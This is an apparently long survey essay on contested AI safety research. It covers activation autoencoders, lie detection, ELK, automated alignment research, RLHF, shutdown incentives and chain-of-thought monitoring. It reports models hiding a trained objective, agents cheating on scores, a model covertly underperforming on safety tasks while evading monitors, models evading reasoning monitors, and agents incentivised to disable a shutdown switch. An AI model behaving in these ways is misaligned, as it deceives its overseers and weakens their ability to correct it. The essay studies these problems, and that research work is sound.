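*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that, unlike an activation oracle, doesn't need training questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one.

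Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model had read invented research about biases in the systems that score AI answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about the biases.

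Agents with NLAs could find this out without seeing any of the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But when agents could run a plain text search over only the pretraining documents, they usually found the invented research almost immediately, and NLAs added nothing. NLAs did help when agents had all the training data, because the agents then tended to search the wrong part of it.

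The researchers also trained these NLAs on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for the biases, a clue that a real investigator might lack. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea that the model was exploiting a scoring system.

Anthropic also used NLAs to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA descriptions suggested this belief in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions showed the same signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

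Since the researchers couldn't check the belief itself, they checked whether the measurement changed when it should. It generally fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model toward the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. This is decent evidence that NLAs detect something related to being tested, but it doesn't show that the percentages are right. On one test involving blackmail, the NLAs measured less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

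The researchers also checked the NLA's description against the model's behavior. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did, so the description had captured something the model was using.

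NLA descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is hard to avoid because training rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the user is angry" whenever the user is in a hurry. The reconstructor can learn that the phrase means the user is in a hurry and rebuild the activation perfectly, so training would not correct the mistake.

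Some evidence supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev that used a very similar method. The descriptions it produced were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but ordinary probes were better at classifying the same activations.

More training may not solve the problem. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as training went on. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that with more training, descriptions became more useful but also included more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured how well NLAs bring out latent knowledge and detect when a model silently makes something up. All the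 scores improved early in training, but some later got worse.

### Is the model lying at all?

Experiments with planted secrets assume that the model still believes what it denies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, question this assumption. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat it without any sense that it is false. In either case the model would not be lying, so there would be nothing for a lie detector to find.

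The three researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, examined seven families of models built for such experiments and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hold. The model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to think its user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time in new situations.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state their hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. They also checked that some of the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. They then compared how lie detectors performed on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie.

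| Detector | Accuracy on prompted lies | Accuracy on trained lies | AUROC on prompted lies | AUROC on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using its replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Accuracy here gives equal weight to lies and honest answers, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so they often ranked lies above honest answers. Part of the problem was the alarm threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations and which evidently didn't suit the new models.

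A language model that read the written reasoning was best at detecting the trained lies, with an accuracy of 0.82. But this comparison was unfair to the other detectors, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Training a language model to detect lies hasn't helped much either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues reported that such detectors barely beat a well-prompted model on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and that larger models given only a prompt often did better.

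### When nobody knows the answer

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the answer they were trying to elicit, whereas ELK is about questions that nobody can answer. They had labels for the movie reviews, they had planted the secret words, and they could get the censored facts from another model. Even when Anthropic studied models' beliefs about being tested, it knew which transcripts came from tests.

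This limitation is justified because, as Mallen and colleagues note, researchers could not measure their progress on questions that human experts cannot answer. Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity in tests of lie detectors. To prove that a model believes something other than what it says, researchers must already have some way of detecting the lie, so the tests include only lies that people can detect in at least some setting.

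Researchers can also use cases with known answers to build their tools, by choosing the layer, the alarm threshold or the wording of a question. CCS separates statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true, so its inventors scored it both ways and kept the better result.

A more serious problem is that a human simulator could pass many of these tests, because people know the right answers. Suppose a test has 200 questions and people get 20 of them wrong. A simulator that always gives the human answer scores 90%. An honest reporter that makes mistakes on a tenth of the questions, regardless of whether people get them right, also scores 90%. Only the 20 questions that people get wrong distinguish the two, because the simulator gets all of them wrong and the honest reporter should get about 18 right.

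A better experiment would use questions whose answers can't be checked until later. Researchers could train a model on cheap measurements in a field where it predicts better than experts, and leave one expensive measurement undone. A separate team would choose its methods using only easy cases, then write down what it thinks the model knows about the missing measurement. A laboratory would then make the measurement. The most informative cases would be those where experts had confidently predicted the wrong result. Similar tests could use unproved mathematical statements that a computer-checked proof later settles.

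The researchers would also need separate evidence that the model had the information, such as success at a task that depends on it. Otherwise, a wrong answer might only mean that the model lacked it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes the opposite approach and studies stories built from templates, so that researchers can work out exactly what each activation contains. This works well for measuring how often a tool reports content that isn't there, but it is even further from the situation ELK describes. Cooney and colleagues want to make tests harder by training models directly against the detectors. None of their 13 models had been trained this way.

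Experiments with delayed answers would still cover only questions that somebody can eventually settle. If a method kept working as the questions got harder and the answers took longer, people would have some reason to trust it on questions that nobody will settle, though the reporter could still have learned to answer honestly only where someone might check.

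## Research directions that divide the community

The most disputed plan in AI safety is to have AI systems do the alignment research themselves. The main objection is that some of that research is as hard to check as the answers that ELK is meant to elicit. Researchers also disagree about training models on people's ratings and about mathematical theories of safe AI. In 2025 many of them agreed that models' written reasoning is worth keeping readable, but that agreement may not last with newer models.

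### Handing alignment research to AI

The plan is to start with AI agents that run experiments and give them more of the research as they improve. Eventually they would also choose what to study and judge whether the next model is safe.

Supporters of automating alignment research point out that AI already speeds up the research that makes models more capable. Rohin Shah told Wiblin that practical alignment research is very similar work, in which people look at what is going wrong now, forecast what will go wrong over the next year or so, and run machine learning experiments to fix it. An AI system that speeds up one kind of research should therefore speed up the other, if companies are willing to devote computing power to it. Shah worried more about governance, which takes different skills. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), suggests automating experimental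 work first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else.

In their memos for the 2026 Summit, skeptics asked how automated alignment differs from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a more detailed objection, arguing that even AI agents with no intention of sabotaging the work could convince people that a dangerous model is safe.

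People can check a proof or a program fairly reliably, but they are much worse at judging how much many imperfect experiments reveal about a model that nobody has used yet. Safety assessments depend on that judgment. In most sciences, later results expose errors in judgment. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible ether, until experiments showed otherwise. In alignment, researchers might not discover an error until a misaligned system is already in use.

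The plan also needs many of these judgments in a row, since each generation of AI helps assess the next. Suppose each assessment has a 5% chance of missing a fatal flaw, independently of the others. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI research agents to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same error in many papers.

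Automated alignment research has had its best results so far on problems with a clear score. In April 2026, nine Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If the weak model answered 60% of questions correctly and the strong model trained on correct labels answered 80%, a score of 0.97 would mean that the model trained on weak labels answered 79.4% correctly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

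Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten other problems, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small open model. Each method could use one chip for about 30 minutes. The agents were scored on the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests, so a method had to help on every test to score above zero. For example, a method that closed 40%, 30% and 20% of the gap on three tests would score 29%, but one that closed 50% on two tests and none on the third would score zero.

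The best methods improved on the original model in all ten cases, including on a test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to larger models. The researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. On all seven problems these people worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

That comparison favors the agents because they could learn from each failure, while the people had to submit an idea without trying it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of two points, the best one would score about five points too high. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in bulk,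 at about $4 an hour, for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Two-thirds of those cases involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is closer to what the plan requires, because a weaker model was improving a stronger one. But someone had already decided which ten problems mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems of this kind, and they name ELK as a task that is harder to supervise.

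AI does much worse when it has to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The standard error is about five points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. Human researchers scored an estimated 77%. Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), and none did clearly better than chance.

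Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Random guessing would score that low less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its question.

The human figure is also somewhat doubtful. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The estimate reached 77% after they discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues dropped the pairs with low confidence or similar scores. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which is too little for a considered opinion. Still, if experts agree this little about which proposals are good, nobody has a reliable standard for training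 AI to choose between them.

AI research in general shows a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers people later published. The models found the right topics but rarely the concrete approaches researchers later pursued. Expert reviewers thought the AI proposals lagged most in their chance of success, and ideas that matched no human paper did worst.

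The most troubling evidence concerns models' willingness to do safety research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without admitting it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. Openly refusing some of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap between the two framings.

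This is a problem for Shah's argument. If a model quietly does less than two-thirds as well on safety work, speeding up capabilities research will not speed up safety research equally, however similar the two are.

Evan Hubinger takes a middle position. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls automating research a very good plan but thinks people must keep working on the hardest problems themselves. He argues that they may need to solve some of those problems before they can trust an automated researcher, and that people who have never worked on a problem are poorly placed to judge an AI system's solution to it.

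The dispute continues because each side is thinking of a different part of the research. A useful experiment would give a team of AI agents a lot of mixed evidence about a model with a hidden flaw, and score the team only on its final judgment of whether the model is safe. Success would be much stronger evidence than another benchmark result.

### Training on people's ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's opinions of a model's answers to change how it behaves. Raters compare two answers, A and B, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring A is

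σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>),

where σ is the same function that a probe uses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 73%. Developers then train the original model to produce answers with high scores. They can also replace some of the raters with AI.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He never thought RLHF would be enough, because people can't evaluate the consequences of everything an AI system does, and a system could behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he thought researchers should build the simple solution first to learn where it fails. More ambitious methods also need the same parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers still have to train them on the judge's decisions.

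One objection is that RLHF made AI more useful and so sped up the race toward AGI. A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that ChatGPT, released two months earlier, had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. He roughly guessed that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

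Nobody can test how AI would have developed without RLHF. Companies had strong commercial reasons to develop something like it, which makes Christiano's estimate of a small effect more plausible. But those reasons also weaken his case for the benefits, since others would probably have done much of the work anyway.

The other objection is that RLHF hides problems. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain an error that raters always notice, and another 2% contain an error that they never notice. Ideal training on ratings would remove the first kind and leave the second. The error rate would fall from 12% to 2%, but raters would notice none of the remaining errors.

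Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or use weak raters and have stronger ones look for what they missed. He also thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. His answer is convincing as long as stronger raters exist, but it doesn't help once no one can check a model. He agreed that RLHF would need fixes before then.

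Researchers now disagree about whether good behavior in training carries over to situations that training didn't cover. Few still argue about whether to train models on feedback at all.

The evidence on how well alignment training generalizes is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Chen and colleagues found that training methods generalized when agents had optimized them against several varied tests, but not when the agents had used only one. Both results suggest that the choice of training data matters a great deal.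 Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, was less encouraged, writing in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but doesn't find this very reassuring. In early 2024 he had listed three ways that training could produce a model with bad goals, and in late 2025 he reviewed them:

| How misalignment could arise | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
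|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the world rewards gaining power and resources | 20–25% | Developers have hardly begun such training |

On this account, good behavior today is weak evidence about the third danger. A model that learns to run a business for profit over a long period has reasons to gather money and influence, and to hide any goals its developers would want to change.

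Shah doesn't expect catastrophic misalignment by default. He told Wiblin in December 2025 that companies were training models on tasks lasting a week at most, so he expected the models to learn to seek short-term rewards instead of forming ambitious long-term plans.

The two men disagree less than they seem to, because both expect the length of the training tasks to matter. Researchers could train small models on increasingly long business simulations to see whether, and at what length, the models begin to hide their goals. Hubinger wants to study the problem in roughly this way.

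### Mathematical foundations and provable safety

Some researchers prefer to study goal-directed systems in general rather than the models companies have built. One problem in this field, called agent foundations, is how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. If an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if people switch it off first, it gains by disabling the switch. If its designers also award 10 points for a shutdown, the agent has no reason to prefer either outcome, and so no reason to keep the switch working. With 11 points for a shutdown, it will try to get itself switched off. MIRI researchers studied this problem in 2015 without finding a satisfactory solution.

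Supporters value such work because it would apply to any agent of this kind, including ones far more capable than today's. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, methods tested only on weaker systems could fail on the more capable ones, where they matter most.

Critics doubt that the theory describes real models. Google DeepMind's researchers stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown just by giving it clearer instructions, and the points example gives no reason to expect that to work. A theorist can answer that Gemini isn't yet the kind of agent the theory is about. That may be true, but then experiments on Gemini can neither support nor refute the theory, which is largely why the disagreement has lasted so long.

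Provable safety is related to this work but more practical. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI system will meet that specification. Its co-authors include Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark.

Such a proof is only as good as the model of the world behind it. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is accurate, and there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important. The most anyone can then conclude is that the risk is no higher than

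0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%.

This figure could change a lot with a better world model but hardly at all with a better proof. The method should therefore work best for narrow systems in well-understood settings, such as software that controls part of a power grid. It is much harder to apply to a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

Proofs are becoming easier to produce. In November 2026, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Theoretical work might be among the easier kinds of safety research to automate, since a computer can check a proof without relying on anyone's judgment. But somebody still has to choose definitions that match what people care about, which a proof checker can't do.

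Company researchers' main objection to theoretical approaches is that they may take too long. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They accept that some theoretical approaches could give stronger guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time, since they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They prefer methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training process.

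The same plan assumes that capabilities will not jump suddenly for a given increase in computing power and research effort. If so, researchers can test each method on one generation of models and correct it before the next, and nobody needs a method that works for an arbitrarily capable system. Soares rejects that assumption, and someone who shares his view would find DeepMind's approach inadequate even if it works well today. Hubinger is again in between. He expects developers to eventually need a training method that they can trust the first time, but he hopes to establish that trust by testing the method on models with deliberately planted flaws, not by proving theorems.

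### Keeping reasoning readable

One proposal is to ensure that people or other models can keep checking a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. This mainly means avoiding training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning or to work without writing it out.

In July 2025 the proposal became one of the field's broadest points of agreement. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. They include Bengio, Hubinger and Shah, as well as Hendrycks and Nanda, who disagree with each other about interpretability.

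"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. A model may need to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem, and it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. Neither is guaranteed to last. More reinforcement learning could make the text less readable, and new designs might let models reason without text. The paper recommends that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

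People who agreed to these modest requests could still expect very different things from monitoring. In December 2025, Shah's median estimate was that monitoring would remain useful for about four or five years, while many others feared it would break down within one or two. Hubinger thinks only a lucky accident of training could make readable reasoning reveal a model's intentions in general. He would prefer to train models to report their intentions and knowledge honestly, which is close to ELK's goal.

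The evidence from 2026 favors the pessimists. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Mowshowitz concluded in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company has no apparent plan to fix this, although he thinks monitors who see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute found more generally, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that the visible reasoning of leading models is becoming less informative.

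These findings don't contradict the 2025 paper, which already described the opportunity as fragile, but they make its advice harder to follow. If a design with unreadable reasoning turned out to be much cheaper or more capable, a company that refused to use it would fall behind one that used it. Developers would then need to agree among themselves not to use such designs, just as they need to agree in order to slow down.

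### What the contested directions have in common

Most of these directions require somebody to rely on the results or give something up. People who hand alignment research to AI have to act on conclusions they can't fully check. Feedback training changes the product, so its value depends partly on whether a more useful product makes the race toward AGI worse. Because the field is small, a researcher who spends five years on agent foundations takes that time away from work on the models that companies are about to release.

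Interpretability and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) gained their support when backing them required much less. A company could fund an interpretability team without changing how it trained its models, and someone who expected ELK to fail could still welcome a few people at the Alignment Research Center working on it. If the work failed, the world would be about as safe as before.

People who disagreed about much else could endorse keeping models' reasoning readable while models wrote it out anyway, but a company has much more reason to object once this means turning down a better model. Interpretability has followed a similar course. Few people objected to studying the inside of a model, but they began to argue when others proposed treating an inspection that found no problems as a reason to release the model.

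## What a lack of criticism shows

People often call a position uncontroversial because they can't find anyone arguing against it. Hardly anyone in AI safety writes essays in favor of racing toward AGI, and most criticism of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) appears in comment threads or in a few paragraphs of longer essays. Interpretability could also have seemed uncontroversial before 2023, but it has had open critics since then.

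How much silence shows depends on how many people have thought about a claim and how likely a doubter is to write. Suppose 30 people know a subject well and nine of them think it is a mistake. If each of the nine has a 5% chance of publishing an objection in a given year, the chance that none of them does is

0.95⁹ ≈ 63%.

A year without criticism is certain if everyone agrees and 63% likely if nearly a third don't, so it is very weak evidence of agreement. With 100 doubters, the chance falls to 0.6%, so silence would be strong evidence of agreement. But if those 100 people feared for their jobs and each had only a 1% chance of writing a criticism, there would be a 37% chance that none of them did.

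### Agreement or a shared phrase

If people agree on the merits, they should still agree when the wording becomes precise, and those who know the subject best should agree at least as much as everyone else. Agreement that ELK is important passes this test weakly, since most of the eight knowledgeable people who rated it thought it important. Agreement about circuit analysis fails the test, because the people who felt qualified to rate it were split.

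Another possibility is that people use the same phrase to mean different things. A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* called the AI safety community a "conflationary alliance", saying it grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, with people who don't. The commenter thought Tegmark was right to separate them.

An alliance is conflationary if it forms because its members use one word for different things. The term comes from Critch's (2023) essay *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Drawing on interviews he had conducted mostly as a doctoral student, Critch argued that people use "consciousness" for very different things without realizing it. They tend to apply the word to whatever inner experience they value in themselves, so they all agree that consciousness matters morally.

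One reader objected that Critch had steered people away from near-synonyms such as "awareness" and "experience" and asked them to describe the components of consciousness instead. The people he asked might have sounded much more alike if he had let them use those words. Similarly, two AI safety researchers can describe interpretability differently and still both want to know what a model is computing. Showing that an alliance is conflationary requires finding members who want incompatible things.

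One commenter in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* was annoyed that Tegmark had left out their position. They wanted people to pursue global coordination and invest in safety in case coordination failed, but thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop while others continued. This commenter and a PauseAI campaigner could agree that racing toward AGI is dangerous but disagree about whether Anthropic should train its next model.

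Amodei and Coxon both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, at least six weeks before Coxon announced his resignation from Amodei's company.

### Agreement that costs nothing

If a subject draws few objections because supporting it requires no sacrifice, criticism should appear once it starts to take people or money away from other work.

Interpretability fits this well, since Segerie's complaint in 2023 was partly that other subjects were losing out. People who don't build AI also give up little by opposing racing, as do people who build it but think that only other companies are racing. People start to object when somebody proposes that a particular company should stop.

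### Few workers, few critics

A subject may also escape criticism because hardly anyone works on it. For its 2025 review, Arb Research estimated how many people worked full-time on each area of technical safety and listed the critiques it found. The last column shows the number of critiques divided by the midpoint of the staff estimate.

| Research area | Full-time staff | Critiques listed | Critiques per 100 staff |
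|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting model outputs in and after training | Over 500 | 8 | Under 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 8 | 5 |
| Sparse coding (including SAEs) | 50–100 | 5 | 7 |
| Data attribution | 30–60 | 0 | 0 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 1 | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's research) | 1–10 | 1 | 18 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 4 | 73 |

Reverse engineering has eight critiques and extracting latent knowledge has one, but reverse engineering also has about five times as many people. If both areas drew critiques at the same rate per worker, we would expect 1.6 critiques of the smaller one, and it would get one or none about half the time. So the single critique doesn't suggest that researchers find work on extracting latent knowledge unusually convincing. That critique, about a problem to solve before building a deception detector, is also listed under reverse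 engineering.

The number of people working in an area can't fully explain how much criticism it receives. Natural abstractions, a theory of how minds form concepts and whether one mind's concepts translate into another's, has four critiques and at most ten people working on it. Data attribution, which traces a model's behavior back to particular training examples, has no critiques and at least 30 people. The reason may be that a general theory of concepts makes many claims that critics can dispute, while almost anyone can welcome a tool for finding bad training data.

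These counts are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and warned that technical critiques are "somewhat rare" and that it had probably missed many of them. For example, its entry on extracting latent knowledge doesn't list Soares's objections from 2022. Another entry included a nonexistent critique with a placeholder web address until someone from the organization the entry described complained.

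Criticism can also take time to appear. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimates that 30 to 60 people work on pragmatic interpretability and lists no critiques of it. But Nanda's team announced its change of direction only in December 2025, and a critic had responded by the following year.

### The price of speaking

Other employees may be keeping quiet too, like Tegmark's contact at a top AI company, who was afraid to sign the 2025 statement on superintelligence. But the OpenAI researcher who saw no danger in signing pointed out that some colleagues had signed a petition for SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. As far as the researcher knew, none of them had faced pushback.

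But if employees are worried about the future, as another commenter suspected, assurances about the present won't produce many more signatures. Employees may also not know how many of their colleagues share their doubts. Some people may have chosen not to sign for reasons unrelated to their careers. One commenter noticed that the organizers' email to signers urged them to "take our future back from Big Tech", which could put off sympathetic people who work there.

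If fear keeps people quiet, many should prefer to give their opinions anonymously. By July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and 267 (24%) had withheld their names. The statement was about as safe for company staff to sign as a public statement on AI risk can be, since company leaders had signed it too. Some of the 267 may only have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. But employees would be unlikely to feel freer to sign a statement that their chief executive had refused to sign.

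If employees at the companies oppose racing, this kind of fear would hide it. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that employees who risked public controversy could expect a stern email or a sudden meeting. Even after leaving, this person felt too cautious to say much more about it.

Elsewhere, social pressure can hide the opposite opinion. In a discussion among alignment researchers, one person who organizes private events wrote that their circle thinks much less of anyone who works at an AI company, especially on capabilities. Another keeps their distance from people who take such jobs. Anyone in that circle who thought joining Anthropic was right would have good reason not to say so.

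On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* expected downvotes for complaining that most of the money, power and influence in effective altruism was on the racing side. They gave no figures. But people who oppose racing and people who work at AI companies can each feel outnumbered, depending on where they are, so it is hard to tell which way the public record is biased.

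Fear explains much less about interpretability and ELK. Nanda publicly criticized his own team's former approach and still leads the team.

### Money and easy results

One writer on alignment was suspicious of how popular interpretability had become, and compared its popularity to support for the space race. The United States spent 4.4% of its federal budget on space at the peak, and the technology for landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon is much like that for landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, AI companies might support interpretability because seeing inside a model helps them build a better product.

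A researcher replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The researcher gave a simpler explanation for its popularity, which is that people can define an interpretability project clearly, make progress on it, and quickly find out whether it worked. Most research that could help align AI far more capable than today's lacks these advantages, and the researcher often argues that the field chooses problems that are easy to work on over those that matter more.

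Other participants suggested that interpretability attracts young researchers because it also trains them for well-paid engineering jobs. One replied that people might instead choose interpretability because they already like machine learning engineering.

The researcher's explanation seems right about why so many people joined the field, but it doesn't explain why few of them criticized it, because clear results also make failures easier to see. DeepMind's team lost confidence in SAEs largely because it could compare them with ordinary probes on practical tasks. A field with clear results should attract people quickly and then draw detailed criticism from its own members, as interpretability did. Theoretical work on ELK is much harder to test, so a failing approach could last longer without anyone being able to prove that it is failing.

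Researchers may also hesitate to criticize work that their own funders support. Arb Research describes sparse coding as funded by "everyone, roughly". Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports many of the areas in the review and paid for the review itself. Still, the five critiques of sparse coding suggest that shared funding hasn't discouraged all critics.

### Who gets asked

Surveys can also make researchers look more united than they are by missing the people who disagree. The clearest dispute about this is over the survey of 59 attendees conducted before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security.

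One critic said the organizers mostly invited people who shared the outlook of Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, and Trajan House, an office building for effective altruist organizations in Oxford. By this account, the organizers then recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled the guests, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and extinction risk.

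An organizer accepted that the guest list leaned this way, and thought it fair for an event about extinction risk. But they doubted that the memos had influenced the answers much. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading any. The organizer also thought the results showed a wide range of views.

Another commenter replied that this missed the point, because several other groups also care about extinction risk:

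- people around MIRI
- people around PauseAI
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study interactions among many AI systems and their effects on society
- people around Anthropic, who are more favorable to racing than the Constellation circle

One attendee thought that about two and a half of these five groups had decent representation. The commenter cared less about numbers than about whether the organizers had invited the strongest critics from each group, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI, and guessed that the Summit would get a medium score.

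If the 30% estimate is right, even a large majority at the Summit is weak evidence about the whole field. Of the 59 attendees, 43 (73%) wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power. That is about 22% of the field (0.3 × 73%), so the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 92%, depending on what the other 70% think. The extremes are very unlikely, and the 30% was only a guess, but the missing groups would matter most on a question about racing. PauseAI and Anthropic would shift the average in opposite directions, so including both might barely change it but show much more disagreement.

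### Racing, interpretability and ELK

The best explanation for the lack of open disagreement about racing is that people who stay at the frontier and people who want them to leave can both condemn it in the same words. The two sides do seem to agree that competition makes AI more dangerous, since people on both sides argue for this in detail and under their own names.

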